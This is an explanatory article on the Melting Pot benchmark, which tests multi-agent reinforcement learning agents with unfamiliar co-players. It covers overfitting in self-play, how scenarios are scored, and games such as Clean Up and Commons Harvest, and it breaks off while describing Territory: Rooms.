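# Melting Pot and other tests of how AI agents behave with unfamiliar co-players

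## Why agents are tested with players they have never met

Melting Pot is a suite of tests for artificial agents that share a world with other agents. The agents first learn a game together. The test then puts them into the same game with players they have never met and records how well they do. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues enlarged it in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). The name comes from immigration. Agapiou and colleagues liken the mixing of trained agents and strangers to people from many cultures settling in one place.

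The suite belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain its basic terms with a game in which three robots move about a grid and collect apples. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots standing next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. An *agent* is the decision-maker that controls one robot. At each step it receives an *observation*, which covers the whole grid in some games and only the part near the agent in others, including Melting Pot's. It then picks an action, which can be to move in one of four directions, collect, or do nothing. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action.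 After the step the agent receives a *reward*, a number such as +1 for a collected apple. A full run of the game is an *episode*, and the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode is its *return*. Learning starts from a policy that picks actions at random, and over many episodes the algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to higher returns.

The rule for handing out rewards determines what kind of game it is. If all three robots get +1 whenever any of them collects an apple, they have a common interest. Chess is a *zero-sum* game because the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the rewards always add up to zero. *Mixed-motive games* fall between these two, with players' interests partly agreeing and partly conflicting. The foraging game becomes one if only the robots that helped to collect an apple get the reward, because each robot gains by reaching the apples first but none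 can collect the high-level ones alone. Driving is a more familiar example, since everybody wants to avoid a crash but also wants to get home quickly. Most of Melting Pot consists of mixed-motive games.

### How a group comes to fit only itself

A common way to train such agents is *self-play*, in which an agent plays only with copies of itself or other members of its training group. It is popular partly because it needs no human partners. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapted a driving policy from Boston to Singapore by having copies of it drive among each other on a map of Singapore. The share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

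Training scores are harder to interpret when several agents learn together. When a single agent learns, its environment stays fixed, so a rising return means that the agent has got better at dealing with that environment. With several agents, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, one agent's return also depends on the policies of the others. Those other agents are part of its environment, and they are learning too. A rising return therefore doesn't show whether the agents have become better at the game or only used to each other.

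Suppose eight players each meet the other seven once per episode. At each meeting, both players show red or blue, and each gets 1 point if the colours match. At first everyone picks at random. By luck, red comes up slightly more often, so showing red earns slightly more points on average. The learning algorithm then shifts everyone toward red, which increases red's advantage. Eventually all eight players always show red, and each scores the maximum of 7 points. A second group of eight, trained with the same algorithm but different random numbers, happens to settle on blue, and its members also score 7 each.

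If a red player replaces one of the blue players, it scores 0, each of the seven remaining blue players drops from 7 points to 6, and the group's average falls from 7 to 5.25. The red player never learned how to respond to blue, because once its own group had settled on red it never saw blue again, and nothing in its training rewarded an ability to switch.

The problem is worse with a third group, whose members start with red but change colour after any mismatch. They never mismatch among themselves, so to an observer they look exactly like the red group.

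| Player from | Points in its own group | Points alone among seven red players | Points alone among seven blue players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red group | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Blue group | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Switching group | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The training score in the first column does not distinguish the three groups, whose differences show only when they play with strangers.

The red and blue groups have each learned a *convention*. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines this as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. It gives languages as an example: two English speakers can coordinate, as can two French speakers, but a mixed pair may not be able to. Researchers find out whether conventions clash by putting separately trained agents together, which is called *cross-play*. Melting Pot contains a game similar to the toy one, called Pure Coordination, in which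 players gain by converging on a colour and have no reason to prefer any particular one.

Real agents show the same effect, though less cleanly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents several times over, changed nothing between the runs except the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. In a game of laser tag on a small map, two agents from the same run earned 30.44 points between them on average. Two agents from different runs earned 20.03. The proportional loss is

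$$\frac{30.44 - 20.03}{30.44} = 0.342,$$

so these agents lost about a third of their score by meeting a partner that the very same procedure had produced. On another map, larger and harder to see across, the loss was 71.7 per cent.

The loss was much smaller in two other games from the same experiments. It was 0.3 per cent where the agents just gathered apples and 2.2 per cent where they each had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination, which seems right. Agents overfit to their co-players more when one player's best move depends more on what the other is doing.

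As a remedy, they also tried training each agent against a mixture of different policies instead of one constant partner. On the harder laser-tag map, the loss fell from 71.7 to 15.0 per cent. Agents from different runs earned 15.90 points together, up from 5.71, while agents from the same run earned slightly less than before (18.72, down from 20.15). This is fairly direct evidence that an agent's training partners cause much of the problem.

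Newer experiments suggest that agents can score well with their training partners yet play worse with unfamiliar ones than they did before training. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used a standard algorithm called MAPPO to train agents for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The agents had an average return of 18.49 with their own partners but only 2.99 with ten outside partners. Their return with those ten partners was 9.81 points higher before training, when they acted more or less at random. The drop apparently occurred because the trained agents followed fixed routes through the kitchen and kept colliding with partners who moved differently.

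Luo and Li also found that a team's score can make one of its members look better than it is. In a navigation task, training with a different algorithm raised a team's return by 1.07. But when they paired one of the trained agents with the untrained version of its partner, its return was 0.12 lower than it had been before training. All of the team's improvement had come from the partner and from the two agents' adjustment to each other.

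### A test set made of players

Other parts of machine learning routinely deal with a similar problem. A program that learns to label photographs could memorize the ones it trains on, so researchers keep some back as a held-out test set and judge the program only on those. Leibo and colleagues observed that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted counterpart, and built Melting Pot to supply one. Without such a test, Agapiou and colleagues warn, researchers may think agents are improving when they are really becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior".

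Melting Pot tests agents with players held out of their training. Agents may practise the game itself without limit beforehand, but they face the new players *zero-shot*, meaning without further training.

The analogy with photographs is good but imperfect. Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so a program that has learned the general pattern can expect to do well on them. Held-out players are whatever their designers chose to build, and a group in self-play may never have produced anything like them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that for a group to do well, its self-play should already have explored behaviour similar to that of the held-out players. A low score can therefore mean that the agents stuck to their own habits, or merely that the held-out players behaved very unusually.

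The 2021 paper's more original argument is about the work needed to create new tests. Labelling another thousand photographs is dull but easy, whereas Leibo and colleagues compare building a new test environment for a single agent to designing and programming a new computer game. Using several agents in one game reduces this work. The other players are part of an agent's environment, so replacing them changes the task. An agent that has learned to harvest beside cautious neighbours faces a new problem beside greedy ones, even though the map, objects and rules are the same. One game can therefore provide four tests if the agent plays it with four different groups of strangers. Reinforcement learning can train the strangers too, so nobody has to script their behaviour by hand.

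Leibo and colleagues call a game without players a *substrate*, and a substrate with a particular group of held-out players a *scenario*. They made about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates. The 2022 version has over 250 scenarios and over 50 substrates, so there are around four or five scenarios per substrate.

Creating unfamiliar co-players still takes work, because someone has to decide what they should be like, train them, and check that they behave as intended. The approach also saves effort in testing only one kind of novelty. A hundred new groups of co-players in the same game will reveal a lot about how an agent copes with other players, but nothing about how it would cope with a new map.

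### The self-driving fleet

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car manufacturer to explain what they want to measure. The manufacturer has to build a whole population of drivers, each of which will act on its own. It does not know which other drivers they will share the road with. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or they may sell so well that they soon make up most of the traffic. The proportion could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its cars or a government bans human driving.

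The first of Melting Pot's three requirements for self-driving cars is that they do well, individually and in groups, across a range of situations in which individuals depend on one another. The second is that they deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals, including people. A fleet trained only with its own cars might have settled on a convention for who goes first at a junction that would be useless among human drivers.

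The third demand, which Leibo and colleagues call *universalization*, is that the behaviour remain acceptable if everyone adopts it. A car that always forces its way into a junction saves time as long as the drivers around it brake, and it may look excellent in tests with strangers. If every car did the same, nobody would get through. A rigid division of labour also fails this test. An agent that has learned only to clean and another that has learned only to harvest may do very well together, but a group made up entirely of either one will fail. Because a universalization test needs no strangers and developers could easily run it during training, Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures and do not count it as a test of generalization.

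### Forerunners

Researchers were judging strategies by how they did against unfamiliar players long before deep learning. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) invited people, mostly game theorists, to submit programs for a repeated two-player game. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, won this tournament of 14 entries and a second one with 63.

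Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving code running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats, but the field suited it unusually well. The entrants knew how the first tournament had gone, and many had designed programs to get along with something like Tit for Tat. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, programs tuned by automated search took most of the top places. The best original entry, which was not Tit for Tat, came sixteenth. A strategy's ranking therefore depends partly on the other players, and the same must hold for any benchmark whose designers choose the unfamiliar co-players.

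A second line of work, from robotics, studies *ad hoc teamwork*, which means cooperating without prior coordination. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set it as a challenge for the field, with pick-up soccer as the model. A decent player can join a game in a foreign country, with no common language, and work out within minutes where to be useful. The paper's proposed test replaces a random member of a competent team with the candidate agent, then compares the team's score with its score when a rival candidate fills the same place. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained together often perform well as a team but poorly with unfamiliar teammates. Partner tests in Overcooked and the card game Hanabi are similar, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the approach to language models that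 have to work together through conversation. All of this work assumes that teammates share a goal. In a mixed-motive game, a stranger may try to exploit the agent, and an agent that has only had cooperative partners has had no chance to learn how to respond.

The most direct precedent comes from competitive games. The developers of the systems that learned Capture the Flag, Dota and StarCraft II checked their progress against opponents kept out of training, and according to Leibo and colleagues this worked well enough that agents eventually beat human professionals. But those opponents each tested one system in one game. Melting Pot provides ready-made, unfamiliar co-players for dozens of games, most of them neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, so that different research groups can test their agents with the same co-players.

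## How a test scenario is put together and scored

Results from different research groups are comparable only if they all run the test the same way. Melting Pot therefore has strict rules for testing but almost none for training.

Researchers first train agents on a substrate for as long as they like. Agapiou and colleagues say that "anything goes" at this stage except training on the test scenarios. A training algorithm may show each agent what the other players see and what rewards they receive, which can help it learn. The test does not supply that information, so agents that depend on it will do badly. Researchers can also build their own unfamiliar players for the agents to practise with.

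Training produces a *focal population*, the set of finished policies under test. In their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues used the group that had trained together, such as seven agents for a seven-player game. These agents then play with a *background population* of players that Leibo and colleagues call *bots*. Melting Pot's designers trained the bots in advance, and the bots stay out of everyone else's training.

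The test is zero-shot, but the focal agents can still adapt to the bots during an episode. A policy's input is everything the agent has observed and done since the episode began, so an agent with a memory can watch the other players and respond to them. This matters in Clean Up, a seven-player game in which each apple is worth 1 point and apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard to do it. In one scenario, the bots switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps. A focal agent can notice the pattern and clean while the bots eat, if it learned to respond to such patterns in training.

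### The substrate as a mathematical object

Leibo and colleagues define a substrate as an *N*-player partially observable general-sum Markov game, written $\mathcal{M}$. In a *Markov game*, all players act at the same time, and what happens next depends only on the current state of the game, the players' actions and chance. *General-sum* means that the rewards can add up to anything, so the definition covers zero-sum games, games of common interest and everything in between. *Partially observable* means that each player sees only some of what is going on. The game has these parts:

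- A finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$. In Clean Up, a state includes where everyone is standing, where the apples are and how dirty the river is.
- An observation function $\mathcal{O}$, which determines what each player sees in each state. In most substrates this is a window of 11 by 11 squares that reaches nine squares ahead of the player but only one behind.
- A set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as moving, turning or cleaning.
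- A transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the probability of each possible next state.
- A reward function $\mathcal{R}$, which gives each player's reward for that step.

Agents aren't told these rules and have to discover them by playing. Observations and actions can differ between substrates, so a policy for one doesn't carry over to another, and researchers train a new population for each.

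### From seats to a score

A scenario specifies which of the game's $N$ seats go to the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues do this with a vector $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$, where $c_i = 1$ if seat $i$ goes to an agent under test (a focal player) and $c_i = 0$ if it goes to a bot (a background player). For example, $(1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$ describes a seven-player game with three focal players and four bots.

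For each focal seat, the test draws a policy at random from the focal population $f$. For each background seat, it draws a bot from the background population $g$. Every draw is independent of the others. The players then play an episode, and the score is the average return of the focal players, called the *focal per-capita return*:

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,:\, c_i = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[ R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) \right]$$

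Here $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$ lists the policies in all $N$ seats, and $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})$ is player $i$'s expected total reward when those policies play together. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policies that the test might draw, from $f$ for focal seats and from $g$ for background seats. The sum covers only the $m$ focal seats, where $c_i = 1$, so it leaves out the bots' returns.

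The bots still influence the result, because every focal player's return depends on the whole list $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Leibo and colleagues describe fixing the bots' behaviour as a reduction of the game, since that behaviour can then count as part of the rules, leaving an ordinary game with $m$ players.

Researchers estimate the averages by running many episodes. Varying the bots between episodes helps, since otherwise the score could depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, the software has drawn new bots at the start of each scenario episode since version 2.1.0.

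Two of the Clean Up scenarios show how the calculation works. In one, three focal players join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat. In the other, four focal players join three bots that eat but never clean. The player counts are real, but the returns below are invented.

| | Three focal players, four cleaning bots | Four focal players, three free-riding bots |
|---|---|---|
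| Vector $\mathbf{c}$ | (1,1,1,0,0,0,0) | (1,1,1,1,0,0,0) |
| Focal returns | 110, 90, 40 | 20, 15, 5, 0 |
| Bots' returns | 5, 0, 10, 5 | 40, 35, 45 |
| Focal per-capita return | 240 / 3 = **80** | 40 / 4 = **10** |
| Bots' average return | 20 / 4 = 5 | 120 / 3 = 40 |
| Total for all seven players | 260 | 160 |

The scores for these two episodes are 80 and 10. If two more episodes of the first scenario gave 95 and 50, the estimate for that scenario would be the average of the three scores, 75.

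Raw returns need rescaling before anyone can compare them across scenarios. When four bots clean the river, apples are plentiful and even a mediocre agent will collect many. An eight times higher return with cleaners than with free riders therefore doesn't mean that these agents are eight times better at dealing with cleaners.

The score also doesn't depend on how the focal players divided their apples. Returns of 80, 80 and 80 give the same score as 110, 90 and 40, or 240, 0 and 0. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing Commons Harvest: Closed, a game in which a few players can occupy rooms full of apples and keep everyone else out. If agents took turns instead, they might collect just as many apples with much less inequality, but the score would be no higher.

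### Residents and visitors

The two Clean Up scenarios also illustrate Melting Pot's two main modes. A scenario is in *resident mode* if focal players outnumber bots and in *visitor mode* if bots outnumber focal players. The 2022 scenarios for Clean Up range from two focal players with five bots to six focal players with one bot. Both versions of Melting Pot also include some scenarios with equal numbers of focal players and bots, which belong to neither mode.

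Resident mode mostly tests whether a group's way of cooperating survives when a few strangers join. In the scenario with three free riders, the focal players have to do all the cleaning, and cooperation could easily collapse. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal players clean at once, which makes apples grow so fast that the free riders cannot eat them all before the cleaners get back.

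In visitor mode, a focal player usually joins players who already have their own conventions, and it has to work out what those are and respond sensibly. Sometimes the sensible response is to go along with them. In a game called Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when more of the plants are the same colour, and players differ in which colour is worth most to them. One scenario puts four focal players who prefer red among twelve bots that persistently plant green. The four cannot turn the whole field red, and trying to slows the ripening for everyone, so they do better to help with the green berries.

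A population can do well in one mode and badly in the other. For example, Leibo and colleagues used a standard algorithm, A3C, to train agents for Pure Coordination, an eight-player colour-matching game. The agents averaged 4.4 points among themselves and 4.0 when a bot replaced one of them. But when a single focal agent joined seven bots that all favoured the same colour, it averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 points, depending on the colour. Agents trained directly with those bots scored between 3.2 and 3.7, which shows that much higher scores were possible.

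The high resident score is unsurprising. With seven focal players and one bot, six of the seven others a focal player can meet come from its own population, and its old habits still work with all six. Leibo and colleagues make the same point in their description of this scenario. A population can therefore score well in resident mode with almost no ability to adapt to strangers, at least in games where players interact in pairs and one stranger cannot do much damage.

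### Why a fixed division of labour does badly

Independent draws can also change how many agents do each job. Suppose seven agents train together on Clean Up, and two learn only to clean while the other five learn only to eat. This could work very well in training, where all seven play in every episode and there are always exactly two cleaners. According to Leibo and colleagues, two is also usually the most efficient number.

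In the test, each focal seat gets its own random draw from the seven policies, and the same policy can come up more than once. In the scenario with four focal players and three free riders, the probability of drawing no cleaner at all is

$$\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.26.$$

The river then stays dirty for the whole episode. Another 42 per cent of episodes have exactly one cleaner, which is too few to keep apples growing quickly, and 7 per cent have three or four. Only a quarter have the usual two. The scenario with four cleaning bots can have too many cleaners. Each of its three focal seats has a two-in-seven chance of going to an agent that earns nothing and cleans a river the bots are already cleaning.

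Leibo and colleagues built in this penalty deliberately because they want agents to divide labour during the episode, by looking at what the others are doing. An agent that cleans when nobody else does and eats otherwise loses little from random draws. A population of specialists can also partly protect itself by having plenty of each kind.

Whether the penalty is reasonable depends on the application. It suits the self-driving fleet, because the manufacturer cannot choose which of its cars will meet at a junction. It makes less sense for a warehouse whose owner buys two robots for packing and five for carrying and always runs all seven. Specialists would work well there, so a low Melting Pot score would not be a reason to reject them.

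### Universalization mode

The first version of Melting Pot also included a much harsher test of specialization, called *universalization mode*, which uses no bots. The test repeatedly draws one policy from the focal population, puts a copy of it in every seat, and records the average return. The seven specialists from the Clean Up example would score nothing, whichever one the test drew.

Leibo and colleagues found real cases close to this. The most extreme was in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, in which players get food from two cycles of reactions and have to keep both going. Agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE averaged 237.9 points when they played among themselves and 1.5 in universalization mode. The same agents scored between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, so the weakness would have been easy to miss without the universalization test. Each bot in those scenarios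 specialized in one of the two cycles, and the bots probably did some of the work that the focal agents could not.

Results from another algorithm, V-MPO, support the idea that specialization is the cause. Leibo and colleagues trained one set of V-MPO agents to maximize the whole group's average reward. In Clean Up, where some players have to clean while others eat, these agents scored 188.6 points among themselves but 13.5 in universalization mode. In Commons Harvest: Open, where all players have the same task of leaving enough apples for the patch to grow back, agents trained the same way scored 65.7 among themselves and 65.9 in universalization mode.

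Developers can easily avoid any loss by having all players share a single policy during training. The focal population then contains only that policy, so universalization mode is identical to ordinary self-play. Identical copies can still divide up the work because each sees something different. For example, one might clean because it happens to start near the river.

Melting Pot 2.0 has no universalization mode. Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor mode, and none of their scenarios fills every seat with copies of one policy. Ecosyste.ms records that version 2.0.0 of the software replaced all the old scenarios, bots and substrates, so the original universalization tests are gone. Researchers can still run a universalization test themselves, but in the standard scenarios only the random draws for focal seats now penalize specialization.

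### Roles

The 2021 protocol fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same kinds of observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues extended it to asymmetric games by giving each seat a *role*, which determines what the player in that seat can see and do.

The two-player game Daycare shows why this is useful. One player is a parent and the other a child. The parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and is happy to eat any of it, but all fruit looks the same to the parent. The child can eat only one kind of fruit and knows which kind, but it can reach only the shrubs and cannot tell them from trees. If the child goes too long without eating, it has a tantrum, during which the parent gets no reward. The child therefore needs the parent to pick fruit it can't reach, and the parent needs to learn from the child which kind to pick. A policy for one role would be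 useless in the other.

The 2022 version creates such games with *substrate factories*, functions $F(\mathbf{r})$ that take a list of roles $\mathbf{r}$ and return a substrate with one seat for each role on the list. Researchers have full access to the factory during training, but they do not know which lists of roles the test scenarios will use, how many seats will be focal, or what the bots will be like. The number of players can also vary. In Fruit Market, where apple farmers and banana farmers can trade with one another, two scenarios have 16 players and the other two have 12.

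For a focal seat with role $r$, the test draws at random only from the policies that can play that role, written $f(\cdot \mid r)$. This relaxes the penalty on specialization, but only between roles. Some of a population's agents can specialize as predators and others as prey without risk of being put in the wrong seat. But if two predators rely on one always chasing and the other always guarding the exit, random draws can still break up the pair.

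The distinction between resident and visitor mode is less informative when players have roles. Predator Prey: Alley Hunt has eight prey and five predators. A scenario where all the prey are focal and all the predators are bots counts as resident mode because the focal players outnumber the bots, and the reverse counts as visitor mode. In both cases, every focal player's teammates are also focal, so neither scenario tests cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. The other two scenarios test this by placing a single focal predator or a single focal prey among twelve bots.

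### Why the bots' returns do not count

In the invented Clean Up episodes, the free-riding bots collected three times as many apples as the focal players, but the bots' apples did not affect the score. It may seem odd for a test of social behaviour to exclude the rewards of more than half the players in some scenarios. The obvious alternative is to add up everyone's rewards.

Agapiou and colleagues reject this because some of their games, such as their version of rock, paper, scissors, are zero-sum, so the total is the same however well anyone plays. They wanted one main measure that would work for every game in the suite, and focal per-capita return does. This is a good reason not to use the total everywhere, but it doesn't show that focal return is the better measure in the mixed-motive games that make up most of the suite. In those games, focal players can sometimes raise their score at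 the bots' expense, which makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of cooperation.

Both versions of Melting Pot therefore propose secondary measures that researchers can calculate from the same episodes. The *background per-capita return* is the bots' average return. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it could indicate how deploying the trained agents would affect people. In the invented scenario with four cleaning bots, it is 5. A single value means little, but researchers can compare the values for several focal populations that visit the same bots, because any differences must then come from the visitors or from chance.

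The other measure shows how evenly the bots' rewards are spread. Leibo and colleagues subtract the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1. With $n$ bots, and with $r_i^+$ as bot $i$'s return (or zero if the return is negative), the formula is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| r_i^+ - r_j^+ \right|}{2n \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^+}.$$

The four cleaning bots had returns of 5, 0, 10 and 5. The absolute differences between them, counting each pair twice, add up to 60, and the denominator is $2 \times 4 \times 20 = 160$, so equality is $1 - 60/160 = 0.625$. If all four returns were the same, it would be 1. When only one bot earns anything, the formula gives $1/n$ for $n$ bots, or 0.25 for four, rather than the 0 that Leibo and colleagues report. The lowest possible value therefore depends on the number of bots, which matters when comparing scenarios of different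 sizes.

Leibo and colleagues tried both measures on their own agents. They left out zero-sum games, where any gain for the focal players is a loss for the bots, and resident-mode scenarios, which have too few bots for a reliable average. On average, bots earned more with agents trained to maximize the group's reward than with agents trained to maximize their own, usually without any loss of equality. The main exception was a version of the game of Chicken, in which a player does best by being aggressive towards someone who backs down. There, agents trained on group reward greatly raised the bots' average return but made the bots' returns slightly less equal, probably because there were too few of these agents for every bot to find one to exploit.

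## The games and the social problems they pose

The number of substrates in Melting Pot more than doubled in 2022, and its project page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, lists more than 256 scenarios. The suite is less varied than these figures suggest, because many substrates are variants of one another. Agapiou and colleagues describe the rules of 49 substrates, which fall into about 18 families. One family has 15 members, and another has seven, all of them kitchens.

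All the games take place on a flat grid of squares. A player usually sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels. Players can step in four directions and turn left or right. Most games add a few actions, such as cleaning a river or firing a beam that "zaps" other players. Each game has between two and sixteen players, and most of the 2021 games have around eight. People can play many of the games with a keyboard.

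Most of the difficulty in these games is in working out how to deal with the other players, and the images probably matter less than the number of pixels suggests. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used four of the games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms, and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. To speed up training, the organizers shrank each square to a single pixel. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, this made no significant difference to performance.

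### Public goods and shared resources

Clean Up, the seven-player game of apples and a polluted river, is about a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Pollution builds up at a constant rate. The dirtier the river gets, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim from the game for 50 steps. They can use this to punish free riders or just to get rid of competitors.

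Some of the Clean Up bots clean only if others do. In one scenario, six focal players meet a bot that cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. If all six free ride, so does the bot. A "suspicious" version waits for three cleaners, while a "nice" version starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps whatever the others do. The focal players can exploit the nice bot for a while, but they have to do some cleaning themselves to keep it cleaning.

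Commons Harvest is about a shared resource that players can destroy by overusing it. Each apple is worth 1 point, and an eaten apple can grow back only if there are others nearby. The fewer there are within two squares, the longer it takes:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
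| 0 | 0 | Never grows back |

A player alone with an isolated two-by-two block of apples can eat one, wait about 40 steps for it to grow back, and eat it again, which yields roughly 25 apples in 1,000 steps. Eating all four at once yields only 4 apples, and the patch never grows back. A lone player therefore has no reason to take the last apple, except near the end of the episode. When other players are around, one of them may take any apple left on the ground, so everyone is tempted to grab the remaining apples. This is known as the *tragedy of the commons*.

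The three versions of Commons Harvest differ in how easily players can keep others out. In Open, anyone can reach any patch. Closed has rooms of apples that one player can defend by zapping intruders at the entrance, and whoever holds a room can harvest slowly without others taking the apples. In Partnership, a room has two entrances and needs two defenders, who must trust each other to guard one entrance each and not to eat too much.

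In Partnership, starting positions also affect whether focal players must cooperate with strangers. In one scenario, a lone focal player joins six bots that defend a door and harvest sustainably, so it has to cooperate with a stranger. In another, five focal players join two bots of the same kind, but both players who start inside the room are focal. Agapiou and colleagues point out that cooperating with familiar partners is enough to do well there.

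In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, what a player eats affects the others immediately, whereas the harm players do in Clean Up and Commons Harvest takes time to show. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2 points, shared equally among all five players, so the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3 points, shared among everyone except the eater. A player who eats green instead of red therefore gets 0.6 points less, but the group as a whole gets 1 point more. A group that eats only red mushrooms will also eventually run out, because each mushroom eaten gives red ones only a 0.25 chance of growing back, and green ones grow back only when somebody eats green or blue.

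### Payoff tables turned into places

Game theorists often write a social dilemma as a table that gives the rewards for each combination of two players' choices. The largest family of substrates, called "in the Matrix", turns such tables into worlds that players walk around in. Each possible choice becomes a type of object on the map. Players collect objects, and when one player hits another with an interaction beam, both get a reward that depends on what they are carrying.

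Let $\rho_i$ be the number of objects of type $i$ that a player carries. The game treats the player as if it chose option $i$ with probability

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j},$$

where $K$ is the number of options. The player who fires the beam is usually the "row" player, and its reward is

$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A_{\text{row}} v_{\text{col}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{row}}$ is the payoff table, and the formula gives the average payoff the player would get if both players chose at random with those probabilities. The other player's reward is calculated the same way, using that player's table.

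The 2022 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the payoffs of Axelrod's tournament, which the table further down lists. (The 2021 version paid a lone defector 4 points instead of 5.) Everybody starts with one object of each type. A player who then picks up three cooperation objects has four of those and one defection object, so it counts as cooperating with probability 0.8. If it meets somebody who picked up three defection objects, and so cooperates with probability 0.2, its reward is

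$$(0.8 \times 0.2 \times 3) + (0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0) + (0.2 \times 0.2 \times 5) + (0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1) = 0.84.$$

The defector gets 3.84. Two players with the cooperator's objects would get 2.76 each, and two with the defector's objects would get 1.56 each. Defecting still gives a higher reward against either kind of partner, and mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation, so the dilemma remains, but is milder.

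The map adds several things that the table lacks. Players cannot see what others are carrying, but they can watch what others pick up. Objects can run short, as when seven cooperative bots pick up all the cooperation objects. In the eight-player versions, called Arena, players can choose whom to approach. In the two-player versions, called Repeated, players interact only with each other, usually more than 50 times once the agents have learned to play.

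With a different table, the same machinery poses a different problem. The entries below are one player's payoffs, with its own choice named first.

| Game | First option | Second option | Both first | First against second | Second against first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | Dove | Hawk | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

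In Chicken, both players do worst when they both play hawk. In Stag Hunt, both do best when they hunt stag together, but a player who hunts stag scores nothing if the partner hunts hare. Bach or Stravinsky rewards players only for agreeing. Half of them get 3 points for agreeing on Bach and 2 for agreeing on Stravinsky, and the other half get the reverse. In Rationalizable Coordination, players score 1, 2 or 3 points for agreeing on a colour, depending on which colour it is. In some scenarios the bots have all settled on the worst colour, and a visitor should still go along with them, because choosing a different colour scores nothing.

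Different bots can call for opposite behaviour under the same rules. A visitor to seven unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores highest by always defecting. Other bots cooperate until someone defects on them, then defect for the rest of the episode, so a visitor to seven of these does better to cooperate. The visitor doesn't know which kind it has met, and the obvious way to find out is to defect once, but that permanently ends the second kind's cooperation.

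Coins, a two-player game outside this family, presents a similar dilemma without a payoff table. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Some of the game's bots punish a player who takes their coins by taking coins of either colour for a while. Harsher bots seek out the focal player's coins, even though this lowers their own score.

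### Property and attack

In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn points by owning walls. A player claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint at it from up to two squares away. The paint takes 25 steps to dry (100 in the 2021 version). The wall then rewards its owner at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step, for as long as the player holds it.

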